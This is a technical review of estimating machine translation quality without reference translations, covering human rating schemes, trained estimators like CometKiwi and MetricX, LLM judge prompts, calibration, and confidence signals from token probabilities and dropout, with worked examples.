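# Estimating machine translation quality without references, and what it shows about detecting unreliable AI outputs

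## What it means to judge a translation without a reference

Machine translation quality estimation uses only a source text and its translation to predict how good the translation is. It does not compare the translation with a reference, which is a translation that people already treat as correct. The systems that make these predictions, called estimators, range from small regressions to large language models. Translation businesses use them to decide which machine translations a person should check. People face the same difficulty with AI systems more generally when they have to judge an answer without knowing the correct one.

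The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for estimators. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the estimator's task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano." and the English translation "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is fluent but wrong, because the Italian means "We don't speak Italian." In the illustration, the translation gets 25 points out of 100.

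Suppose a translator has supplied "We don't speak Italian." as a reference. A reference-based metric can then work entirely in English. The simplest kind counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. "I don't speak Spanish!" needs three, because "I" becomes "We", "Spanish" becomes "Italian", and the exclamation mark becomes a full stop. If punctuation counts as a word, the reference has five words, so the edit rate is 60%. But "None of us speaks Italian." is a fair translation too, and it gets a worse score than the wrong one because it needs four edits, or 80%.

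Newer metrics compare learned representations of meaning, so they should handle this pair better, but they still depend on the reference. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested COMET, a neural metric that takes the source, the translation and a reference. Its average score for good German-to-English translations was 0.89. When they replaced the source with an unrelated sentence, the score fell only to 0.85. When they replaced the reference instead, it fell to 0.43.

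The errors can't be detected from the English sentence alone, so an estimator has to use the Italian to establish that "parliamo" is first person plural, that "italiano" means the Italian language, and that the sentence is not an exclamation. Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which a reader can judge from the translation alone, from adequacy, which is whether the translation preserves the meaning of the source. Adequacy includes preserving ambiguity in the source. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could mean either man. If a reference translation is specific about which man is meant, as it may be, a metric based on that reference will penalise a translation that keeps the ambiguity.

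They conclude that comparison with the source should be the primary way to judge adequacy, not a fallback for when references are missing. They seem right about how to define adequacy, but that doesn't make estimators more accurate today. In the 2025 competition, several old reference-based metrics matched human judgments of individual translations better than the estimators did. A reference can contain errors and is only one of many possible translations, but it is still useful evidence that an estimator doesn't have.

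### What estimators predict

Researchers have used several kinds of human judgement as targets for estimators to predict, and these measure slightly different things.

The oldest of those still in use is a measure of correction work. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, began with translation edit rate (TER), the count used above: insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts of a word sequence all cost one edit, and the total is divided by the length of the reference. Their human-targeted version, HTER, replaces the ready-made reference with one written for the occasion. A person corrects the machine's output, changing as little as possible, until it is fluent and has the right meaning. HTER counts the edits between the output and that correction:

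HTER = edits needed ÷ average number of words in the existing references

The number of edits is divided by the length of the existing references because annotators could otherwise lower the rate by writing long corrections. For "I don't speak Spanish!" the rate is again 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. For "None of us speaks Italian." it drops from 80% to zero, since nothing needs correcting. On 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems, Snover and colleagues found an average edit rate of 49.6% against four existing references and 33.5% against the tailored ones, so about a third of the apparent error was just different wording.

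HTER measures editing effort, which is only loosely related to the harm an error can cause. The translation "We speak Italian." means the opposite of its source, but inserting one word corrects it, so its HTER is only 20%.

Direct assessment is simpler. A person reads the translation and scores it from 0 to 100. WMT adopted it as its official method in 2017. It is quick and needs no special training, but the scores vary a lot and don't show what was wrong.

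In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), people mark the errors and a formula computes the score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that WMT still used in 2025. A segment, the sentence or short passage being scored, loses 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 0.1 for each minor punctuation error. A segment too garbled to mark loses 25. If an annotator marks "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error, the Italian example scores −5 − 5 − 0.1 = −10.1. If the annotator marks "I" for "we" as minor instead, it scores −6.1.

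Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and kept 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart. The weight is therefore not an estimate of how much damage a major error does. The sum also grows with the length of the text, which causes some odd results. Under the rules that WMT (2025) published, a passage with six major errors scores −30, which is worse than the −25 given to a passage left entirely untranslated.

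Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between these last two schemes. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark each error as minor or major, without naming its type, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors visible. One annotator gave 70 to a German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that translated "entered" as "typed in". A translation of a sentence about vegetables that changed chard to lard got 17. ESA is attractive because it costs less than MQM, which can cost up to about ten times as much per rating as a direct score. It seems to lose little in exchange. Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with earlier MQM ratings of 12 systems and one human translator, and found that it put 74 of the 78 possible pairs in the same order, as many as a repeat of MQM with new annotators.

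WMT's 2026 ratings use a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators see three translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds in an English-to-Japanese trial and reduced disagreement between annotators.

The choice of rating scheme can change how translations rank. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate ten English-to-German translations from the 2020 competition, one of the three human translations rose from last place under the conference's own 0-to-100 ratings to third under MQM. The raters also differed, so the scheme may not explain the whole change. Still, an estimator trained on one kind of rating reproduces that kind of rating and misses what it misses.

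### Confidence, quality and fitness for use

People often confuse three things, only some of which these scores cover. The first is the translating model's confidence, the probability it assigned to the words it produced. Confidence can be low even when the translation is correct. For example, a model may split its probability between "We don't speak Italian." and "We do not speak Italian." because it is unsure which correct wording to use. Confidence can also be high for a wrong translation if the model has learned a wrong association well.

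One entry in the 2025 competition, UvA-MT, used a language model's confidence directly as a quality score. Its developers adjusted the model so that the likelihood it assigned to a translation would correlate with the translation's quality, then submitted the average likelihood per word piece. The entry scored 0.466 on agreement with people about which translation system was better, while a baseline that used only the source text scored 0.509. One weak entry does not show that confidence is uninformative, but it is a reason not to treat confidence and quality as the same quantity.

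A translation's quality is different from its fitness for a particular use. Writing "Spanish" for "Italian" is a major error worth 5 points wherever it occurs. The error causes a moment's confusion in a chat between tourists, but it may bring the wrong interpreter to a hospital reception. Freitag and colleagues left out the "critical" severity level found in many MQM schemes, because what counts as critical often depends on the context.

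The 2026 guidelines bring the two closer together by describing scores in terms of how much editing the translation still needs. According to Zouhar and colleagues, 85 to 100 means no or minimal proofreading, 65 to 80 light proofreading, 45 to 60 substantial revision, 25 to 40 a major rewrite, and 20 or below a complete retranslation. WMT (2026) also supplies instructions for each text, such as how formal to be, and failure to follow them counts as an error. Even so, a 50 may satisfy a reader who only wants the gist, but it won't satisfy a company that publishes without an editor.

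### Agreement on translations and agreement on systems

Researchers test an estimator by comparing its scores with human ratings, and they do so at two levels. Segment-level agreement concerns individual translations. System-level agreement concerns which translation system is better overall, usually judged by averaging its segment scores. An estimator can do well at one and badly at the other, as in this invented case of two systems translating three sentences:

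| Sentence | People, system A | People, system B | Estimator, system A | Estimator, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

The estimator's averages are exactly right because its errors cancel out, so it correctly ranks system A higher. But it picks the wrong translation for sentences 1 and 2, and an accurate average doesn't help someone decide whether to publish sentence 1.

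An estimator can agree with people about which translation systems are better, yet often disagree with them about individual translations. In the 2025 competition, the organisers prompted GPT-4.1, a general language model, to score translations without references. On the 14 language pairs that had references available, Lavie and colleagues placed it in the top group for system-level agreement, which concerns the ranking of whole systems, but in the eighteenth group for segment-level agreement, which concerns individual translations. For two translations of the same source, it matched the human verdict (better, worse or tied) just under half the time. A claim that an estimator "agrees with people" therefore means little unless it specifies the level, and segment-level agreement is what matters for catching individual bad outputs.

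### Discrimination and calibration

Scores that order segments well also need to be calibrated before people can act on them. Calibration is how well a stated score or probability matches the quality or error rate that people then observe. It differs from discrimination, which is how well the scores separate good outputs from bad ones, whatever scale they are on.

Suppose two of four translations are free of errors and two are flawed. One estimator gives the good ones a 99% and a 98% chance of being error-free, and the flawed ones 96% and 95%. Its discrimination is perfect, since both good translations rank above both flawed ones. Its calibration is very poor, because its scores imply that about 97% of such translations are error-free when only half are. A second estimator gives all four a 50% chance, which matches the observed rate exactly but is useless for choosing between them. The first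 estimator is more useful because, with enough rated examples, someone can map its scores onto realistic probabilities, while rescaling the second estimator's identical scores can't separate the good translations from the flawed ones.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed translation gets a worse score than a randomly chosen error-free one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On Chinese-to-English translations from the 2023 competition, the widely used estimator CometKiwi reached 0.794 for the weakest of three translation systems but only 0.657 for the strongest, where it ranked about a third of such pairs in the wrong order. Other estimators in the study showed a similar drop, and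 Garland and Berger suggest that quality estimation will get harder as translation improves.

AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Anyone deciding whether to accept a translation also needs a cut-off, and a cut-off that suits one set of scores may not suit another. WMT (2026) set the human score for an error-free segment at 85 or more, and advised participants not to apply that number to scores from other sources without checking it.

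### Where estimates are used, and why translation is a good test

The 85-point rule is part of a new WMT task, detecting error-free segments, which the organisers tied to practical uses. These include publishing translations without human intervention, passing acceptable segments through while sending doubtful ones to an editor or an automatic correction system, and filtering the data used to train language models. Estimates also help developers compare models and prompts.

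The consequences of a mistake differ between these uses. If an estimator flags a good segment, the business pays an editor to read something that needed no work, or a developer throws away usable training data. If it passes a bad one, the error reaches a reader or the training set. An estimator that is good enough for filtering millions of training sentences, where some mistakes of both kinds are tolerable, may not be good enough for deciding whether to publish a translated safety notice.

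Translation shares a central difficulty with open-ended questions put to a language model, because both have many correct answers, most of them unknown. Translation has one advantage, which is that a competent bilingual person can check the output against the source text and usually say what is wrong. People have done this checking on a large scale, and WMT has released human judgements of translations from every year since 2008, first as rankings and later as direct assessment, MQM and ESA scores.

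Much of this evidence also comes from blind tests. In 2026, participants had to submit their predictions by 2 August, and the organisers expected the human ratings to be complete only around September, so nobody could tune an estimator to those ratings. *In the Blind* (2026), a study of machine-built references, counts 102,060 annotation items in that year's release, with 561,481 marked errors in the output of 48 systems.

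## Estimators trained on human ratings

Most estimators learn from human judgements like these. A developer takes translations that people have scored and trains a program to predict the score they would give a new translation, given its source. Early programs used word counts and similar statistics, and later ones used representations learned from large amounts of text. Some recent estimators prompt a general language model and need no ratings for training.

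### Hand-built features

Quality estimation began as "confidence estimation", a narrower task than judging whether a translation is good. In *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, Gandrabur and Foster (2003) worked on a tool that suggests the next few words while a translator types. The tool's translation model gave each suggestion a probability, but these probabilities were often poor. Gandrabur and Foster trained small neural networks to predict whether a suggestion was correct, meaning it exactly matched what a human translator had written at that point. The networks used the model's probability and other clues, such as how rare the source words were and how many candidates the model had discarded during its search.

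They then set the cut-off so that the tool would accept 80% of the correct suggestions. For the weakest translation model, the tool rejected 66% of the wrong suggestions when it used the model's own probabilities and 77% when it used the better network. For two stronger models the gain was only about one percentage point, so the method mostly helped where the original probabilities were bad.

Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues studied whole sentences in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (2004). They used 91 features and labelled their training data automatically, scoring translations with reference-based metrics and calling the best 5% or 30% "correct", according to *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (Specia, Cancedda and colleagues, 2009). The finished estimator needed no references, but it had learned to predict the results of a metric that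 needed them.

Specia and colleagues thought a clear boundary between good and bad translations might be hard to find, so they predicted a continuous score instead. For some of their data, professional translators had rated English-to-Spanish translations from 1 (translate again completely) to 4 (fit for purpose). The predictions were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7 points, which is a lot on a scale three points wide.

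They also separated "glass-box" features, which come from inside the translation system, from "black-box" features, which need only the two texts and some general language data. In a test on French-to-English translations, about half of the most useful features were black-box. This mattered because customers of commercial translation systems usually can't inspect the internals. Most of the estimators in the rest of this section are black-box.

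WMT's *Shared Task* (2012), the first competition for estimators, used English-to-Spanish news translations. Three professional translators scored each one from 1 (translate again from scratch) to 5 (little or no editing), and entrants had to predict the average. The organisers supplied a baseline with 17 features, which the documentation of QuEst, an open-source toolkit for extracting such features, lists. They fall into these groups:

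| What they describe | Features | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Source complexity | Word count, average word length, punctuation count, how probable the sentence is under a language model, how many translations its words usually have (counted two ways), how many of its words appear in a large corpus, and how many of its words and short phrases are rare or common there (six features) | 13 |
| Fluency of the translation | Word count, punctuation count, repeated words, and how probable the sentence is under a language model | 4 |
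| Adequacy | None directly, though a regression can compare the two word counts and the two punctuation counts | 0 |

So 13 of the 17 features describe only the source, and none compares the meaning of the two texts. A toy regression with one feature of each kind shows why that matters. Let L be the number of words in the source, U the unpredictability of the translation (an average per word, from a language model), and D the difference in word count between the two texts. Suppose the regression is:

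predicted score = 5 − 0.05L − 0.2U − 0.1D

A 30-word source with a 22-word translation and an unpredictability of 6 scores 5 − 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.5, which is close to "translate again from scratch". That is a reasonable guess, since the source is long and the translation reads oddly and probably omits some of the content.

The source "Non parliamo italiano." has three words, and the wrong translation "I don't speak Spanish!" has four. If the unpredictability is 3, the score is 5 − 0.15 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 4.15. The correct translation, "We don't speak Italian.", also has four words and is about as predictable, so it gets 4.15 too.

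Training can't fix this, because the three features are identical for both translations and any choice of weights gives them the same prediction. Training chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error. If people rate the wrong translation 2 and the correct one 5, the shared prediction of 4.15 gives a total of 2.15² + 0.85², or about 5.3. Other weights could move the prediction to 3.5 and lower the total to 4.5, which is the minimum for this pair. Of the 17 baseline features, only the language-model probability of the English could separate the two translations, and it doesn't depend on what the Italian means.

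Researchers added richer features. The QuEst toolkit (Specia, Shah and colleagues, 2013) also uses parsers and topic models. But someone had to invent each feature and find suitable tools for each language.

### Learning the features from text

The predictor-estimator, which Hyun Kim and colleagues developed in 2017, replaced hand-built features with learned ones. Only one of its two parts needs quality ratings.

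The predictor trains on sentences and their human translations, which exist in the millions for some languages. It learns to guess a missing word of the translation from the whole source sentence and the words on both sides of the gap. Given "Non parliamo italiano." and "We don't speak ___.", it should learn to favour "Italian". The developer then runs it over a machine translation, one word at a time, and keeps the network's internal numbers for each position. These numbers reflect how well the machine's word fits the source and the words around it. If the machine had written "Spanish" in this example, they should reflect a poor fit.

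The estimator is a smaller network that takes this sequence of numbers and outputs one score, such as the share of words an editor would have to change. It trains on the much scarcer translations that people have corrected or rated.

This design can use the source's meaning, to the extent that it learned this from the sentence pairs, and does not need access to the translation system. However, it needs plenty of translated text for the language pair. It can also mistake an unusual but correct wording for an error, because both are hard to predict.

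TransQuest (2020) and CometKiwi (2022) removed the separate predictor. They start from a cross-lingual encoder, a network that other researchers have trained on text in about 100 languages. The developer joins the source and the translation into one input. The encoder splits it into word pieces and turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers. Each of the encoder's layers updates every vector using all the others, so the vector for "Spanish" comes to depend on "italiano". A small output layer then turns the result into a score.

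Training again uses squared error. If the estimator outputs 0.80 for a translation that people rated 0.25, the squared error is 0.55², or about 0.30. Training then adjusts both the output layer and the encoder slightly to reduce this error. According to Lavie and colleagues, the widely used 2022 version of CometKiwi was trained on direct assessments from the 2017 to 2019 competitions and on a separate set of rated and corrected translations.

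Processing both texts together lets the encoder relate individual words across the two languages, which none of the 17 baseline features could do. But CometKiwi has no access to the rest of the document, a client's glossary or the purpose of the translation, and it returns a score without an explanation. Although the input includes the source, the squared-error objective does not force the estimator to make much use of it. Later tests alter the source to examine how much the estimator uses it.

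Language coverage is another limit, because an encoder can do little with a language missing from its training text. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents BLASER 3, an estimator from Meta that accepts more than 1,600 source languages. It builds on an encoder that gives sentences with similar meanings similar representations, whatever their language. The accompanying collection of human ratings covers 161 language directions, which is large for the field, but most of the 1,600 languages have no ratings in that collection to check the scores against.

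### Marked errors and larger regressions

xCOMET, published in 2024, deals with the missing reasons. As well as a score for the segment, it marks the parts of the translation that it predicts are wrong and labels each one minor, major or critical. For "I don't speak Spanish!" it could mark "Spanish" as major, which tells an editor where to look. It doesn't say what kind of error it has found, and it can't mark a phrase that the translation leaves out, since there are no words there to mark.

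MetricX, Google's family of estimators, kept to a single score but used larger models. The current version, MetricX-25, starts from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Its developers converted the model so that it outputs a number instead of text. Lavie and colleagues describe two stages of training on ratings from the 2015 to 2023 competitions:

1. The model learns from direct assessments, restated as distances above or below the average so that differences between scoring habits matter less.
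2. It then learns from a mixture of MQM scores and direct assessments, with the assessments converted to MQM's range of 0 to 25.

Each training example also has a tag for the type of rating, which is useful because the 2025 competition used MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the other 14. MetricX-25 has versions with and without references. The reference-free version has the same basic inputs as CometKiwi, so its advantages must come from a larger starting model and more ratings.

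Some other entrants in 2025 gave their estimators additional input. Polycand-2 also takes two translations of the same source from other systems. If they disagree with the translation being scored, that can reveal an error. This only helps where other translations exist, and it could mislead if the other systems make the same error.

SEGALE-QE scores long passages. It splits the source and the translation into sentences, matches them, and scores each pair with a MetricX-style model. A sentence with no counterpart gets 25, the worst possible score, and the passage gets the average. This catches dropped sentences, but averaging can make a serious omission look minor. If a translation omits one sentence out of ten and the other nine are perfect, it scores 2.5, even if the missing sentence was the warning on a medicine label.

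### Judge models that list errors

The estimators described so far all need training on rated or corrected translations. In 2023, Kocmi and Federmann showed with GEMBA that a general language model could estimate translation quality from a prompt alone. In the original version, they prompted a GPT model for a score. In the later GEMBA-MQM, GPT-4 receives the source, the translation and some examples of marked errors, and is prompted to list the errors with their severities. A program then adds up the penalties, as in MQM.

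Human ratings affect these scores only indirectly, through the examples and the penalty weights. The main advantage is flexibility, because a prompt can include a glossary, a style guide or the whole document. The drawback is that a judge model hasn't been trained to match its scores to the human scale, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. GEMBA-v2, from 2025, deals with this variation by scoring each segment ten times and combining the results. It also includes the full document as context, and both choices require more computation.

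TASER, another 2025 entry, instead uses the extra computation for reasoning. Its judge is OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The idea is that a model that checks a translation systematically will judge it better than one that responds at once. In that year's results, the reference-free version was much better at ranking systems than at scoring individual segments, so longer reasoning alone did not solve the segment-level problem.

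How much does the prompt matter? Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, tested this on 600 English-to-Russian translations. Three professional linguists marked the errors in each, and two of the three sets of marks served as the standard. The measure was F1, which combines the share of real errors that a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are real. Using the same model, GPT-5.2, they found:

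- GEMBA-MQM's short prompt reached 27.0.
- Detailed instructions with short examples of each error type reached 39.3.
- The same instructions without those examples fell to 31.2, below the 34.2 of a much briefer version.
- Adding worked examples from WMT's own annotations to the best prompt lowered it from 39.3 to 37.0 on average, while examples that several experts had agreed on raised it.

A judge model can learn to make mistakes from carelessly marked examples. Popov and colleagues' strongest system, ORBIT-MC, merges the error lists of three different models and scored 52.1. The third linguist scored 45.5 when measured in the same way against the other two. ORBIT-MC costs about a twentieth as much as expert annotation.

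This result is impressive, but the prompts follow the same annotation rules as the linguists, which gives them an advantage over GEMBA's prompt in a test built on those rules. Matching rules doesn't fully explain the advantage, though, because the brief version of the prompt also beat a prompt based on MQM guidelines when Popov and colleagues tested both on MQM annotations. The linguists' own score of 45.5 shows that careful experts often mark different things.

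### Small judges that run locally

The strongest judge models usually run on another company's servers, which rules them out for many confidential documents. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) tried three open models with at most 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. They use a single prompt to get the errors, a correction for each one, a fully corrected translation and a score from 0 to 100. The model must quote the relevant words from both the source and the translation, so unlike xCOMET it can report an omission.

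Small models report many errors that can't be real. A program therefore deletes any error whose quoted words don't appear in the translation. If the model has listed the same error under several severities, the program keeps only the most severe. For Czech-to-German translations, this removed half of the 44,099 errors listed by Qwen3 and 7% of those listed by Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model.

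The errors that remain after impossible ones are deleted can still be wrong. When Guttmann and colleagues compared the characters that models marked as errors with those that people marked, the best open models reached an F1 of about 10% on Czech-to-German and Gemini 3 Flash reached 18%. Agreement between two human annotators was 30% to 37% across the study's three language pairs. These figures can't be compared with those of Popov and colleagues because they are calculated over characters instead of whole errors and are based on different annotations. An editor who relied on one of these small models to find errors would spend much of the time on false alarms.

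The models did much better at ranking whole translation systems. To save memory, Guttmann and colleagues limited them to one passage at a time, so the models could not catch a pronoun that refers to the wrong person from an earlier passage.

### Giving each check the text it needs

FACET takes the opposite approach to a single prompt for everything. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, argue that different errors need different evidence, so they prompt the same model three separate times:

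| Pass | Text it receives | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Source and translation of one segment | Wrong, missing, added or untranslated meaning |
| Fluency | Translation of one segment | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, style and terminology |
| Consistency | Translation of the whole document | A name or term that appears in conflicting forms |

The fluency pass omits the source text because it might lead the model to comment on meaning. In the German translation of a Czech article about a factory that made metal files, the fluency pass caught a phrase with the wrong grammatical gender. The accuracy pass caught a mistranslation that had turned the tradition of making files into a tradition of pilgrims, which reads fluently without the Czech.

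Each error has a severity from 1 to 4, and a segment's score is the negative sum of its error severities, so errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 give −6. A segment is "error-free" if its score is 0. Two minor errors of severity 2 lower the score as much as one error of severity 4, so small errors carry more weight than they do in MQM.

The document-level pass is the most novel part, but it made little difference. It changed the scores of 10.1% of the 26,885 items that Kim and colleagues compared, and it changed whether a segment was labeled error-free for only 0.7% of segments. They think the model, GPT-4.1 mini, struggled to keep track of names and terms across long documents. It is a small model from April 2025, so a newer one might do better. The document-level pass also misses terms that are mistranslated the same way every time, because they are consistent, so only the accuracy pass can catch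 them.

Kim and colleagues wrote before WMT had released the 2026 human ratings, so they could not check whether FACET's scores were right. One reason for caution is that FACET, on average, ranked human-edited machine translations first among all entries but put translations that people had written from scratch in the middle of the table. The edited translations may really have been more polished, but a judge model without a reference may also give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source and lower scores to people's freer translations.

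### Rewarding the right reasons

Reinforcement learning can train a small language model to score translations and explain the scores. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) applied it to English-to-Malayalam translation, for which no rated data existed. Three annotators scored each of 5,000 translations from 0 to 100 and added short remarks such as "Missed some parts". This is quicker than marking every error.

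During training, the model writes several assessments of the same translation, each with a score, a list of error types and a description. A program rewards each assessment, and the training makes those with better rewards than the rest of the group more likely in future. The reward for the score is:

reward = 1 − |predicted score − human score| ÷ 100

Suppose people gave a translation an average score of 60, and its only error is a missing phrase. An assessment of 72 receives a reward of 0.88 from this formula. It receives another 0.5 because its quality band (71 to 90) is next to the correct one (51 to 70). If it lists both an omission and a fluency error, it receives 0.5 for error types because one of the two is right. Another reward measures how closely the description resembles a model description.

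The aim is to stop the model from reaching a plausible score for the wrong reasons. Sindhujan and colleagues report that models with at most 4 billion parameters outperformed both larger language models and leading encoder-based estimators on this language pair. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the target descriptions from the annotators' remarks, and two native speakers reviewed a sample of 20. The description reward therefore teaches the small model to imitate a larger model's explanations, including any mistakes in them.

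The annotators' remarks also limit where the method applies. In the experiments that use them, the prompt includes them along with the source and the translation. To get the same input for a new translation, a user would first need someone to read it and comment on what was wrong, which is the work an estimator is supposed to save.

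## Reliability signals from the translating model itself

A translation model produces some evidence about its own reliability, and using this evidence doesn't require anyone to rate translations. The model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source text and the tokens so far. Several methods turn these probabilities into a quality estimate. Others produce more than one translation of the same text and measure how much the translations differ.

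### From token probabilities to one score

The simplest score is the average log-probability of the T tokens in the translation:

average log-probability = (1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(token | source, earlier tokens)

A token with a probability of 1 contributes zero and a less likely token contributes a negative number, so a score closer to zero means higher confidence. Dividing by T keeps long translations from scoring low just because they are long. For example, forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 1.5%.

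But an average can hide a single bad word. Suppose the four tokens of a translation have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22, −0.11 and −2.30, which average −0.68. Four tokens at 0.5 have almost the same average, −0.69. Yet in the first translation the model strongly favoured three tokens and gave only the fourth a low probability. That token could be an error, such as "Spanish" where the source has "italiano".

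Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, found a real case of this in two Estonian-to-English translations. Their average log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, but professional translators scored them 62 and 1 out of 100. In the worse one, the model gave very high probabilities to common function words and low ones to content words. The standard deviation of the token log-probabilities shows this unevenness. In the invented example, it is 0.94 for the uneven translation and zero for the even one.

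Entropy takes in the whole vocabulary instead of just the chosen token. At each step it is:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The score for a translation is the average entropy over all steps. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a hundred equally likely tokens give 4.61. The drawback is that entropy doesn't depend on which token the translation contains. If the model gives "Italian" a probability of 0.9 and "Spanish" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever word appears.

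### Running the model more than once

Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one part. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Leaving it on during translation makes every pass through the network slightly different, a bit like consulting several closely related models. If s is the average log-probability of the same translation on one pass, then over N passes:

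mean = (1 ÷ N) × Σ s

variance = (1 ÷ N) × Σ s² − mean²

If three passes through the network, each with different parts active, give a translation scores of −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7, the mean is −0.6 and the variance is 0.007. Scores of −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0 have the same mean but a variance of 0.107, because they depend much more on which parts were active.

It is also possible to generate a new translation on every pass and compare the results. With C pairs of translations, the score is:

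average similarity = (1 ÷ C) × Σ sim(translation i, translation j), summed over all pairs

Here "sim" is any measure of how similar two texts are. Fomicheva and colleagues used Meteor, an older metric that compares wording. One of their Estonian sentences says that people fish for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika. The system translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout on, it also produced "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." For a sentence it had translated well, the versions differed only in details, such as "split" or "gap".

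Generating translations takes more computation than rescoring an existing one, but a user can draw several translations from a commercial model by ordinary random sampling, without access to its probabilities. Researchers use related signals to detect hallucinated translations, and they compare sampled answers by meaning when the output is open-ended.

### The 2020 comparison with human ratings

Fomicheva and colleagues tested these signals on Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs, chosen so that the amount of training data ranged from plentiful to scarce. They trained the translation systems themselves, which gave them full access to the probabilities. Professional translators rated 10,000 translations per pair from 0 to 100, and the test used 1,000 of these, each with six ratings. For comparison, the researchers trained two estimators on 7,000 rated translations per pair. One was the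 predictor-estimator, and the other used BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

The table gives correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The sign is reversed for entropy and variance so that a higher figure is always better.

| Method | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
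|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Entropy | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Dropout mean (30 passes) | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Dropout variance | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
| Average similarity | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |
| Predictor-estimator | 0.374 | 0.386 | 0.477 | 0.685 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
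| BERT-based estimator | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

The dropout mean beat both the plain average and the predictor-estimator for every language pair, though it only narrowly beat the predictor-estimator for Romanian, and it needed no rated translations. Average similarity was the best method for Sinhala and Nepali, which had the least training text. Variance did poorly because it doesn't reflect how probable the translation was. A translation that gets the same low probability on every pass also has low variance.

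All the methods struggled with English-to-German. Half of those translations had human scores between about 81 and 93, which left little variation to predict.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the translation systems were small by today's standards and the trained estimators that these signals rivalled predate CometKiwi and MetricX. But the experiment established that a model's probabilities contain information about translation quality, and that the obvious way to summarise them is not the best.

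### Good translations with low probabilities

A low probability may only mean that there are several good ways to continue. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, give an example from Whisper, a speech model, translating spoken Vietnamese into English. It gave a high probability to "elephants", which was correct, and a low one to "raccoons", which should have been "giraffes". But elsewhere it split its probability between a comma, "like" and "such as", which were all reasonable continuations.

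Their correction adds up the probabilities of all the leading candidates. A program sorts the tokens by probability and finds the last steep drop. If the chosen token is above the drop, its score becomes the total probability of all tokens above it. Otherwise, the token keeps its own probability. For text translation, a drop counts as steep if it exceeds both 0.1 and 30% of the higher probability. Suppose the comma has 0.35, "like" has 0.30, "such as" has 0.25 and the next candidate has 0.02. The only steep drop is from 0.25 to 0.02, so the score for "like" rises from 0.30 to 0.90.

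On four text-translation tests, this method's correlation with quality averaged 0.32, compared with 0.11 for entropy and 0.16 for raw sequence probability. On four speech-translation tests, it was barely better than entropy. The quality scores came from xCOMET with a reference, not from people, which is one reason to be careful with these figures. Another is that the raw probability was the product of all the token probabilities, which penalises longer translations, so some of the method's gain over raw probability may come from averaging.

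The correction can also give a wrong word a high score. If a model gives "Italian" a probability of 0.50 and "Spanish" 0.45, the method scores either word at 0.95. The probabilities alone don't show whether both words are correct translations or only one is.

### Bad translations with high probabilities

A model can also make the opposite, more dangerous error of giving a high probability to a wrong translation it learned from its training text. Dropout may not reveal the error, because every pass uses what the model learned from that text.

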